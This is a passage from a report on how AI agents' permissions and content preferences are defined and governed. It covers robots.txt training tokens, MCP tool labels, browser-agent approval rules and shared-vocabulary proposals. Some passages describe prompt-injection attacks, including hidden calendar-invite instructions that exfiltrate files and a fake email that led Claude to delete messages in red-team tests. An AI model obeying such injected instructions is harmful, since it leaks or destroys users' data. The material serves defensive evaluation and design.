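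The people who ask for the answers also have interests, and digitalmedusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* argues that a broad refusal could deprive them of summaries, translations and AI assistants. In most permission systems Maya sets the rules for her own agent, but under AIPREF the travel site sets a preference about how the agent may help her, and she has no way to respond to it through AIPREF.

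Meanwhile, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave publishers some of what the IETF hadn't. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let British sites opt out of AI features in search, according to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*. Google had nine months to comply and said it would offer the setting worldwide. Publishers still weren't sure how much opting out would protect them if readers increasingly got answers without visiting any site.

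### Four companies and one token

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft of his own to the IETF. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it, and Kelley said that Anthropic had already begun to do so. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing format of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the file would normally name a crawler:

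```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. As in any robots.txt file, the longest matching path takes priority, so a company may train on /press-kit/logo.png. AIPREF's own drafts already included a similar mechanism, but many existing crawlers can read this one without support for new syntax. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognize. He also warns that no existing rule counts as a shared refusal, so even a site that disallows all crawlers has to add the new group.

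| Company | When it plans to support the token |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date given |

The companies gave similar reasons. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI says that a shared signal saves sites from keeping separate rules for every provider, and calls the effort voluntary. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, reports that Google said publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for a simpler control. Google also said the proposal was consistent with the EU's code of practice, so the companies have both a legal and a practical reason to support it.

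Microsoft will push sites toward the token. On 1 March 2027, it will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals of AI use (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Sites that rely on those tags must switch within a month of Microsoft's start date to keep their refusal in effect.

The companies share a token but won't all treat it the same way. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, its own control, which covers both training and "grounding", the use of web pages to support answers in its Gemini apps. If the travel site refuses training, its pages will therefore disappear from those answers too. The site can restore them by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also lifts its refusal of training at Google. OpenAI describes the token as covering only "foundational generative AI training". With the same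 three lines in place, one company's agent might leave the site out of Maya's answer while another's uses it.

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and takes part in AIPREF's discussions, explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that Kelley's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing. The IETF receives more than 1,000 such drafts a year. AIPREF had adopted two other drafts but hadn't yet considered this one. But if the four largest providers of search and AI read the token, it may become a de facto standard whatever the group decides.

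She welcomes a single way to refuse training but asks why the companies didn't add one for search. Google and Microsoft have almost the entire web search market, and the group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition. The two companies could have made it easy for a site to accept search and refuse training in the same format. She also observes that the industry's attention has moved from training to the use of content in answers, which the token doesn't address. Google said it covered only training because discussions on the rest of the vocabulary were continuing.

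Training may also be the easiest use for the companies to give up. Thomson argues that so much content is available that refusals could never have prevented or much delayed the creation of AI. A company can often do without one site in its training data, but it may have no substitute for a current page that answers a user's question, such as one listing a museum's hours this week.

### IETF 127 and the antitrust message

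AIPREF had sessions at IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's mailing-list index (2026) shows that several people had already replied to Kelley's draft and that Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, was asking for proposals on unresolved issues. On 6 November he sent out a draft agenda and polled members about a further meeting in February 2027, so the chairs evidently didn't expect to finish in San Francisco.

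On 25 November the chairs told the group that participants had "increasingly raised questions" about competition law (Nottingham, 2026, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). The chairs will now treat sustained antitrust arguments, on the list or in meetings, as out of scope and disruptive, and will moderate them under the IETF's procedures.

Their reasons were that chairs and participants are "not equipped to adjudicate legal claims" and that such discussions keep the group from its technical work. People may still say briefly that their employer's antitrust rules prevent them from joining a discussion. Anyone with a concern about the IETF's own activities should take it to the organization's lawyers.

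The first ground is sound, because engineers on a mailing list can't establish whether a company has broken the law, and accusing a competitor of doing so is unlikely to help them agree on a definition. But the message also says that the group isn't a venue for "debating market structure", and that topic is harder to separate from the work. The case for a search category depends partly on the claim that a site can't realistically refuse a dominant search engine. Under the new rule, a publisher can say that sites need a way to accept search without accepting AI answers, but the chairs may stop her if she explains at length why sites can't simply leave Google.

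The message doesn't name a company or mention the October announcement, and its rule applies to everyone. In practice, the rule constrains publishers more than the companies they complain about, since Google has little reason to bring up its own market power.

### Capture, deadlock or progress

The group's drafts show little sign of capture in the sense used for the advertising purposes, where one side's objections shaped the text. Taking part by email is free, and the vocabulary's editors come from Open Future and Mozilla, neither of which is a large AI company. Search companies won an allowance for internal training, publishers kept summaries out of the definition of search, and advocates for users and accessibility helped defeat the catch-all category. EFF itself says that it and its allies have resisted some of the proposals they considered most dangerous. Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions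 as minimal.

The group has been closer to deadlock for most of the past year, which affects the participants unequally. When the group can't agree on a category, websites have no standard way to refuse that use, and companies can continue with it. A consensus rule therefore favors whoever benefits from the present situation, which for AI answers means the AI companies and people like Maya who find the answers useful.

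Publishers have looked for alternatives outside the IETF. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes two rival vocabularies that appeared in late 2025 while the IETF was stuck. One came from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and includes "ai-input" alongside training and search. The other came from a licensing group supported mainly by American publishers. Sites can use either today, but AI companies have no obligation to read them.

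The October token is useful progress on training. It gives a definition that an open group has argued over for nearly two years a good chance of wide use, which neither P3P nor the rival vocabularies achieved through wording alone. It also gives the companies control over the next step, and the division of roles shows how far they have moved ahead of the group.

| Role | AIPREF vocabulary | October token |
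|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | The working group, by rough consensus | Kelley, who uses the group's definition of training |
| Assigning | Each AI company, for its own uses | Each AI company, for its own uses |
| Setting the rule | The website or another party that attaches a preference | The website |
| Enforcing | Nobody under the standard, though a law might | The participating companies, voluntarily |
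| Changing the list | A further IETF standard | In practice, the companies that read the token |

The next disputed category will be a better test of the companies' intentions. Kelley's format can carry a token for any purpose, so adding one for AI answers would require no new syntax. If the working group agrees on a definition and Google and Microsoft then decline to read the token, they won't be able to cite the file format as the reason.

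## Action lists and approval rules set by AI companies and platforms

The AI companies behind the training token have more direct control over their own agents. Each company decides what its agent may do without asking, what needs the user's approval and what the agent must refuse. For outside tools, the agent's software can also use a short list of labels from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools.

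### Four labels for a tool

MCP's current version dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. A service's MCP server lists its tools for the agent's application (the client) and may give each tool four yes-or-no labels, called annotations.

| Label | What it tells the client | Default |
|---|---|---|
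| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for web developers, labels a tool that deletes a user account as both destructive and idempotent. The tool is idempotent because deleting the account a second time has no further effect.

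The defaults are cautious. If a server sends no labels, the client should assume the tool can change or destroy things and reach outside parties. But many servers omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

A server can also falsely label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The specification lets each client decide which servers to trust, and most clients trust any server the user has installed.

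Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, raised this problem when the labels were first proposed. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it if they couldn't. MCP's developers compromised by calling every label a hint.

### The same update on two servers

Honest suppliers can disagree too. Suppose Maya's firm keeps client contacts in two databases from different suppliers, and she asks her agent to correct a phone number in both. Each supplier's `update_contact` tool overwrites the old number without keeping a copy. Her application trusts both suppliers' servers and requires approval only if a tool is destructive and not read-only.

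The first supplier follows MCP's contrast between destructive and additive changes. Overwriting a number isn't additive, so the supplier labels the tool destructive. The second follows StackOne, a company that sells connectors for agents. StackOne labels a tool destructive only if it deletes something.

| Server | Read-only | Destructive | What Maya's agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier | No | Yes | Asks her |
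| Second supplier | No | No | Overwrites the number without asking |
| A third supplier that sends no labels | No, by default | Yes, by default | Asks her |

Both suppliers have a reasonable case, but if the new number is wrong, Maya gets a chance to stop only one of the updates. The second supplier's more permissive label also means fewer interruptions for its customers, so other suppliers have a reason to copy it.

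MCP's labels do little to solve Maya's original problem with email. Sending a message adds something and deletes nothing, so a mail service could reasonably label its tool non-destructive. Her application would then let the agent email anyone, because MCP's labels, like those in Yan's study, apply to a whole tool regardless of who receives the message. `openWorldHint` doesn't help either if a supplier gives every tool the same value. StackOne does this because all of its tools call outside services.

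As with OAuth scopes, the risk also depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If Maya's agent has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in a calendar invitation that trick the agent into sending out her private files, even if each tool's labels are accurate. Some developers want labels for these three abilities, so that a client can stop an agent from combining them.

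### Who can change the labels

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2025) listed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's highest-paying class of members. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the fund's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. In practice, then, the same maintainers still control the labels.

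Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two lead maintainers have the final say and can veto any decision. They also appoint the core maintainers, who vote on proposals every two weeks. Seats belong to individuals, so a company can't buy one by joining the foundation. But maintainers have employers, and one of the two leads, Den Delimarsky, was working at Anthropic in March 2026.

Anyone can suggest a new label, but Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally requires a working group to sponsor the proposal and its author to build a prototype. The core maintainers then decide. If no one sponsors a proposal within 180 days, the maintainers close it, though its author can revive it later.

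The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate group to study the labels, but it can only give advice. Its *Tool Annotations Charter* names eight members. Five work for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the other three work for OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The members know what goes wrong when agents use tools, and the discussion is open to others. But none of the eight comes from a consumer group or represents people whose data passes through somebody else's agent.

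By March 2026, five proposals for new labels or closely related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI staff. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early version of another proposal because he couldn't see how its labels would change a client's behavior. This is a good test for any new category, since a label such as "contains health data" is useful only if it would lead some client to ask the user, block the action or keep a record.

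None of the proposals has succeeded so far. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the labels in the July version, and the protocol's index of accepted proposals shows none up to October. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November doesn't include tool labels, though the maintainers may still add some.

Browser developers have made a different list for WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, part of the documentation for a browser-control program, has labels for read-only tools, untrusted content and forms that submit themselves, but none for destructive tools. A client that asks for approval only before destructive actions would need another rule for tools offered by websites.

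### When the agent must ask or refuse

An agent that clicks through a web page may not use MCP, so AI companies also write rules for browser agents. Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, lists prohibited actions and actions that always need the user's explicit permission. OpenAI published its main rules for ChatGPT agent, which can control a remote browser, when it launched the product in July 2025.

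| Act | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT agent at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Prohibited | Ask first |
| Transferring money | Prohibited | Refuse bank transfers |
| Permanently deleting email or files | Prohibited in one version of the guide, ask first in another | No separate rule; ask before actions with real-world consequences |
| Sending a message | Not on the list of actions that always need permission | User has to watch while the agent sends email |
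| Creating an account | Prohibited | No separate rule |

If Maya asks Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents to buy printer paper, only OpenAI's rules let her approve the purchase. Her choice of agent matters more here than any setting she can change. Both rules could be reasonable, since a company that expects hidden instructions on web pages may prefer a ban, while one that sells a shopping service needs a way to allow purchases.

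A company can easily change its own list. One version of Anthropic's guide bars Claude from ever permanently deleting anything, while the other allows it with explicit permission. Anthropic can switch between these rules by editing a help page, without asking its users or any other company.

The categories also overlap. Claude may put "potentially sensitive information" into a website with permission, but it may not handle sensitive identity data at all. If Maya asks it to enter her passport number on an airline's site, the first rule suggests asking her for permission and the second suggests refusing. Claude mainly decides which rule applies. By default, in the side panel of Anthropic's extension, Claude screens its own actions and stops only when it thinks something needs approval. Users can choose a manual mode to review every action.

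Rules about types of website have also changed. During the extension's first pilot, Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. Travis.media's later *Claude for Chrome* reports that users can now grant access to financial sites while the other two types remain blocked, but this is a personal blog and therefore weak evidence of the current rule. Anthropic's guide confirms that a company's administrator can block sites regardless of what an employee allows.

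OpenAI's guide to computer use, by contrast, has developers supply the code that performs the agent's allowed actions. According to OpenAI's sample instructions, that code must also apply the developer's own permission rules. Two companies could therefore build agents on the same model and give them different lists of allowed actions.

### Published error rates

In a January 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that Operator, its first browser agent, asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases where it should have. The test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. In its announcement of the underlying model, OpenAI gave entering login details as an example of an action that required confirmation.

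In early browser tests, Anthropic's staff ran 123 attack scenarios and found that Claude carried out the harmful action 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards, as reported in eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. In one scenario, a fake email told Claude to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude did so without asking. New safeguards reduced the success rate of a set of browser-specific attacks from 35.7 percent to zero, according to BGR.

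The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because one measures missed requests for approval and the other measures successful attacks. Both are from 2025, and the models have improved since. They are useful mainly for showing that a published rule such as "ask before deleting" describes what the company intends, and the agent may act differently.

Michael and Roesner found more such differences in their tests of commercial agents, including very different rules for the same mailbox in two modes of ChatGPT. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they couldn't set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

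Once Michael and Roesner had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Even a user who made the right choice from a good list of categories could therefore be unable to change it later.

### Predefined actions on phones

Apple and Google can set categories for many apps at once because they make the operating systems the apps run on. Apple's App Intents framework lets an app offer actions to Siri, Apple's assistant. In 2024 Apple added predefined actions for common kinds of apps, such as mail, photos and word processing. A developer who adopts one has to use the inputs and outputs Apple specifies. Apple's list, unlike Gmail's scopes, separates creating a draft from sending it, so Siri could in principle handle the two differently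 in every mail app that adopts the list.

Developers can still define their own actions for anything Apple's list omits. But an assistant can't recognize two custom actions as equivalent unless it interprets their descriptions, so Apple's choice of predefined actions determines which requests work the same way across apps.

Android's equivalent, AppFunctions, arrived with Android 16 in 2025. It lets an app offer functions to an assistant on the phone, much as an MCP server offers tools. An assistant needs a restricted system permission to call another app's functions. Because Google controls Android, it can influence which assistants can act and how developers describe the actions.

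The European Commission opened proceedings on this kind of access on 27 January 2026, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The act requires Google to let other companies use Android features as effectively as its own services do. The Commission set out to specify what this means for features that Google's assistant, Gemini, uses. Such proceedings have a six-month limit, which put the deadline in late July.

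Equal access would help Maya if she prefers another company's assistant, because that assistant could then act in her apps as Gemini does. But equal access wouldn't necessarily give Maya or that company any say in the categories. If an app offered one function for all outgoing messages, every assistant would receive the same coarse permission. A rule against favoring Gemini also wouldn't prevent Google from choosing actions that suit its own business, as long as rivals could use the same ones.

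The division of roles is less even here than in banking or health care, since one company often holds several of them.

| Role | MCP labels | Browser agents' approval rules | Apple's predefined actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | MCP's maintainers | The AI company | Apple |
| Assigning | The developer of each server | Usually the company's model | The app's developer |
| Setting the rule | The client's developer and its user | The AI company, with some choices for users and administrators | Apple, the app's developer and the user |
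| Enforcing | The client | The company's model and software | Apple's operating system and the app |
| Changing the list | The maintainers, after a public proposal | The AI company | Apple |

### Plain-language policies still use lists

Most of these lists may be unnecessary if models can judge each action from plain-language instructions. Two 2026 studies roughly test this idea.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ from user to user. They recorded how users state their wishes and, separately, what the software does with those wishes.

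| Form of the policy | What users see | What the software uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 6 | 1 |
| A choice among fixed options | 5 | 4 |
| Security labels, such as public and private | 3 | 4 |
| Rules built from a fixed set of actions or conditions | 2 | 10 |
| Any program the user writes | 1 | 1 |
| None | 5 | 1 |

The middle column adds up to 22 because one system offers both plain language and fixed options. Six systems accept plain language, but four convert it into fixed options or structured rules before using it. The five systems that don't ask users for a policy predict one from the task and express it as structured rules. Of the 21 systems, 18 use labels, options or structured rules internally.

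The designers had good reasons to use structured rules. Ordinary software can check such a rule the same way every time, while a model may interpret the same sentence differently from one time to the next or follow instructions hidden in an email. The count shows that security researchers have preferred structured rules, but it doesn't prove that nothing else works. One system keeps its policy in plain language throughout, and another has no stored policy. Researchers may also rely less on structured rules if models improve.

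*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how well a model can choose permissions from a list. Noyan used a language model to write 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might give their agents. In a separate pass, a model went through a list of 15 permissions and chose the fewest that each request needed. The list included reading email, sending email outside the company, reading a database and writing to the chat service Slack.

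Noyan applied two rules when making the list. First, each permission had to match a credential the company could issue, because otherwise the software couldn't grant it separately. Noyan therefore rejected "internal search", which would have covered several systems that no single credential opens. Second, reading and writing had to be separate permissions where their risks differ. An agent that can read may leak information, while one that can write may impersonate an employee or make lasting changes. The list has no permission for writing to a database because company policy forbids agents from doing so.

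To check the model's choices, Noyan labeled 60 of the tasks without seeing them. The two agreed on 668 of 688 yes-or-no decisions, or 97.1 percent. That figure flatters the model, because most tasks need only a few permissions and even careless labelers would often agree on "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Noyan reports a kappa of 0.917, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 65 percent. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.917 is very good. When Noyan reviewed the 20 disagreements, the human label was wrong in ten, the model's label was wrong in eight, and two remained ambiguous.

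The model did much worse at rating the sensitivity of each task's data as low, medium or high, which is a vaguer judgment than whether a task needs access to a database. Noyan agreed with only 60 percent of these ratings. If both had used the three ratings equally often, chance agreement would have been a third and kappa about 0.4. Most of the disagreement came from tasks the model rated "medium", which Noyan split almost evenly among all three levels.

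The study used synthetic tasks and one human labeler, who also settled the disagreements. Even so, it suggests that a capable model can reliably assign acts to categories if the categories are concrete. That partly supports the plain-language view, because Maya wouldn't have to learn the list herself. It doesn't support removing the list, because the model was accurate with the 15 defined permissions but inconsistent with a loosely defined scale.

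The study also found mistakes in the fictional company's rules. Each department had a maximum set of permissions, and in 46 cases a plausible task needed a permission outside that set. For instance, engineers' agents couldn't read email, though engineers routinely received messages from outside. After Noyan expanded some of the sets, clarified the policy elsewhere and regenerated the tasks, only three conflicts remained. Some of the improvement must come from the model writing new tasks to fit the revised policy. Still, any list owner can use this method to look for missing permissions with little effort before real users run into them.

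Noyan's insistence on real credentials makes every permission enforceable but limits the list to distinctions the credentials can express. The permission for web requests, for example, covers both internal addresses and the public internet. To prevent leaks, Noyan's design blocks an agent from having both this permission and database access, but Noyan acknowledges that this could also block legitimate internal work.

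Neither work shows that different companies need the same list, since each of the 21 systems could use its own categories and Noyan's list serves one imaginary employer. Shared categories become useful when Maya uses more than one product. If she tells two agents to "ask me before you lose any client information," one may count an overwritten phone number as lost while the other doesn't. If both companies had agreed to put overwriting without a backup in the same category as deletion, she could test whether each agent asks before overwriting, and complain to the company whose agent doesn't.

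## Proposals for a shared vocabulary for agents

No AI companies have agreed on a shared vocabulary yet, but several published designs could support one. They differ in what the parties would share: names for the parts of a request, names for purposes, or a format in which every website writes its own rules.

### A small core with industry lists

*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes a signed permission that an agent can carry from one company to another. The permission identifies the agent, the party that granted it, the actions it allows and the limits on those actions. A limit can be a number, a period of time, a list of accepted or refused values, or a text pattern such as "any record whose name begins with claims/".

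The company that receives the request checks every limit and refuses if any of them fails. It can add stricter rules of its own but can't relax the ones in the permission. If $C$ is the set of requests that the permission allows and $L$ is the set that the receiving company allows, the agent can make only the requests in

$$C \cap L$$

Two companies will reach the same decision only if they understand the limits the same way. Madhira therefore reserves 27 core terms, such as `core.recipient_id`, `core.resource_type` and `core.amount`. Every system has to recognize eight of them, which identify the parties, the permission and the relevant times. Most of the others matter only if a permission uses them. Industries can add their own terms, such as `insurance.claim_type`. Each company keeps a mapping from the shared terms to the names in its own software.

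The core terms are fields to fill in, including `core.action` for the action, but the core doesn't list the possible actions. An industry vocabulary has to list them, and Madhira's examples come from insurance and aerospace. Somebody would still have to decide whether "send email" is one action or several. The core also has no field for the purpose of a request.

### One settlement, checked term by term

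In Madhira's main example, an agent for a fictional insurer, MegaInsure, negotiates with a fictional car repair business, BodyShopCo. The agent has permission to settle two types of car claim, for between $500 and $5,000, on 18 April 2026.

When the agent proposes a settlement, BodyShopCo's software first verifies the signature and confirms that it trusts MegaInsure. It also checks that the permission was meant for BodyShopCo, belongs to this agent and is still valid. It then checks the action and the limits in order.

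| Check | Permission | Request for $3,200 | Request for $7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | `claim.settle` | Pass | Pass |
| Time | 18 April 2026 | Pass | Pass |
| Maximum | $5,000 | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum | $500 | Pass | Not reached |
| Claim type | Collision or comprehensive | Pass | Not reached |
| Decision | | Allow | Refuse |

Now suppose BodyShopCo's software stores the amount as `settlement_total`, and nobody has linked this name to `core.amount` in its mapping. The agent again asks to settle for $3,200. The software can't find the amount and rejects the request with the error `semantic_alias_missing`, even though MegaInsure authorized the settlement and BodyShopCo has no objection to it.

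Adding one correct line to BodyShopCo's mapping would fix this. But if an employee links `core.amount` to the field for the deductible, the part of the bill that the customer pays, the software will check the wrong number. A $7,500 settlement with a $500 deductible would then pass both limits. Madhira's design rejects mappings between different types of data, such as a number and a name, but it would miss this error because both fields contain numbers. Madhira acknowledges the danger and would reduce it by having companies review and version their mappings. The alternative is to make every company use identical field names, which few would accept.

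The procedure translates field names but not the values stored under them. If BodyShopCo records a claim as "collision" and the permission uses "auto_collision", the software refuses the request, even if the field names match.

The receiving company would publish a signed file listing the vocabularies it accepts. An agent could read the file before making a request and, if the terms didn't match, choose a different permission or ask a person for help. This is especially useful when several companies have to approve a claim in turn, because the mismatch would otherwise appear halfway through.

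The example also reveals the insurer's limit to BodyShopCo, which normally sees the maximum when checking it. A repair business that knows the insurer's agent can pay $5,000 has little reason to accept $3,200. Madhira warns that permissions can reveal too much and suggests that cryptographic proofs could reduce this, but the core design doesn't require them. The core rules also apply to each request separately, so ten settlements of $5,000 would all pass. An optional extension would keep a running total, but the companies would then have to agree on who keeps it.

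Madhira doesn't name an owner for the vocabularies. An industry group, a regulator, a standards body or just two companies could maintain one. If two vocabularies define a term differently, software must keep the two definitions separate, and the company receiving the request chooses which to accept. This favors large companies, because an insurer that deals with thousands of repair businesses can pick a vocabulary and leave the businesses to adapt.

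### Syntelos: categories of shared purpose

Syntelos is a proposed vocabulary of purposes. It has eight broad groups (relate, share, care, serve, align, trade, operate and govern) that contain 47 narrower categories, such as `/care/treat` and `/trade/lend`. A rule for a group applies to everything in it unless the user makes an exception. For example, Maya could forbid her agent to do anything under `/trade` except make donations, which come under `/trade/give`.

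The case for Syntelos rests on what existing lists leave out.

| Existing list | What it classifies | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| NAICS industry codes | The type of company | Whether a software company is calling to sell something, offer a job or collect a debt |
| UNSPSC product codes | The product | What somebody wants to do with it |
| FIPA message types for software agents | The type of message, such as a request | What the request is about |
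| Phone permissions | The data or device an app can use | Whether an app reads the contact list to find friends or to send spam |

These are fair criticisms, and the first also applies to merchant category codes. Syntelos is meant to be used alongside the other lists. For example, an agent looking for a camera would use `/trade/swap` for the purpose and a UNSPSC code for the product.

Both sides of an interaction use the same category and state their roles separately. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent would both use `/trade/swap`, so neither has to work out that one company's "sales" is another's "purchasing".

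People may still disagree about which category applies. Syntelos defines a category by the outcome that all reasonable participants would recognize as the point of the interaction. If Maya asks her agent to book a dental cleaning, finding a time belongs under `/align/meet`, the cleaning under `/care/treat`, and the deposit under `/trade/swap`. Treating these as separate steps works if the dentist's website also separates them. But suppose Maya lets her agent make appointments and requires it to ask before paying. If one button confirms the time and charges the deposit, both rules apply to the same click.

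Checking a caller's purpose is harder than agreeing on categories for it. In one worked example, a person wants calls from the bank about an existing loan but not calls offering new loans. Both kinds of call fall under `/trade/lend`, so the person's software accepts callers who give their role as "creditor" and blocks those who say "lender". The example assumes that a scammer offering a new loan will say "lender" and be blocked, but a real scammer would say "creditor". The false "treatment" requests alleged in American health care would work in the same way. A certificate could prove that a caller is a bank, but not why it is calling.

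Maya has more reason to trust purposes assigned by her own agent, since it has nothing to gain by deceiving her. But the agent can misunderstand her, and hidden instructions on a website can mislead it.

Syntelos also proposes that developers label tools with purposes, so that an agent could freely use a tool that asks questions but would need approval to use one that makes purchases. Many tools are too general for this. The same payment tool can buy a book, start a subscription or make a donation, which Syntelos puts in three different categories. The agent's model would usually have to choose the purpose each time it used such a tool, and would then be classifying the act that the rule is supposed to control.

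### Permission manifests: each site writes its own rules

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to agree on a vocabulary by letting each website write its own rules. The site puts them in a file called agent-permissions.json, an idea taken from robots.txt, and an agent reads the file before acting on the site. The file covers what an agent does on a page, whereas the IETF's AI preferences cover what a company does with the content afterwards.

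The manifest has two kinds of rules. Resource rules apply to particular parts of a page, such as a button or a form. Each one combines a verb, a reference to the page element, and a yes or no. It can also include conditions, as in this rule for a button that publishes a post:

```
"verb": "click_element",
"selector": "#post",
"allowed": true,
"modifiers": {
  "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
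}
```

This rule lets an agent click the button up to ten times an hour. Another condition requires a person to approve the click. The software that controls the agent's browser can enforce these rules by checking the file before each click, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's model.

Action guidelines cover behavior that isn't tied to a single button. For example, a site could forbid agents from sending direct messages to anyone but its administrators, or require accounts made by agents to have names ending in "_bot". The agent's model has to interpret these guidelines and may get them wrong. A malicious site could also use them to give the agent harmful instructions, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them with the same suspicion as any other text on a web page.

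The resource rules do include some shared categories, in the form of verbs that all sites would use, such as `read_content`, `click_element` and `submit_form`. But these describe what the agent does to the page, and a click can close a pop-up or buy a car. The effect depends on the button, and each site names its buttons in its own way. Maya couldn't use the verbs to write a rule that would work on every site, such as "never buy anything without asking me". A shop could require human approval for its "Buy" button, but only if it wanted to.

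Marro and colleagues built a Python library that reads the manifest, and a tool that explores a website and turns plain-language rules into a manifest. These make the manifest easy to adopt, which matters for small websites that would never set up OAuth. The manifest includes no way to punish agents that ignore it, but a site can block those agents and let the others in, instead of trying to block all agents as many sites now do.

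Even full compliance might not protect a site. If every agent counts only its own clicks, a thousand agents that each respect the limit of ten posts an hour could publish 10,000 posts an hour between them.

Marro and colleagues expect the manifest to suit sites that benefit when an agent completes a task, such as shops and booking services. They think sites that depend on advertising have less reason to welcome agents, because agents don't look at ads. Some companies belong to both groups.

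### When the user agrees and the site refuses

Amazon sells goods and also earns a lot from advertising. In November 2025, after telling the AI company Perplexity to stop, it sued in a California federal court over Comet, Perplexity's browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon claimed that Perplexity was violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Comet acts for its users and should be able to do what they can do.

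On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and concluded that Amazon was likely to win on that basis. Her order did not decide the case, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, put the injunction on hold later that month.

The same appeals court had considered a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016. Power Ventures collected data from Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Power Ventures to a person who wants to open a friend's safe deposit box. The friend's permission isn't enough if the bank has ordered that person off the premises. By this reasoning, Maya can authorize an agent to use her account, but she can't authorize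 it to enter Amazon's computers once Amazon has clearly refused.

Not every manifest would have the force of law. The court also said in the Facebook case that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the federal statute. An agent that clicks a forbidden button on a site it may otherwise visit would probably be in a better legal position than a company that ignores a direct demand to stay away. A manifest could still serve as evidence in court that the agent's developer knew the rules.

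A shared vocabulary could reduce some of these conflicts. Amazon might let outside agents compare prices but not place orders, and separate categories for the two would let Perplexity's agent follow that rule automatically. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it may not want outside agents to do either. In that case it has no use for finer categories, and the dispute is about whether Amazon or its customer should decide what the agent may do.

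### What the standards efforts define

Several standards efforts now address authorization for agents. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) separates the tasks an authorization system must perform, including identifying the agent, recording its goal and deciding whether to permit an action. Most of the standards efforts work on these tasks but don't define names for the actions themselves.

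The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group produced *Authorization API 1.0*, which leaves the names of actions to the software that uses it, as in the example of Maya's two mail services. Madhira regards AuthZEN's work as complementary, because a company could use the API's format to ask whether a request fits the permission an agent has presented.

Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. One is *AAuth Protocol* by Dick Hardt (2026), who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification. It gives every agent its own identity and signing key, so an agent can approach a new service without a developer registering it first. A "person server" represents the user and handles consent. According to Flanagan, this proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

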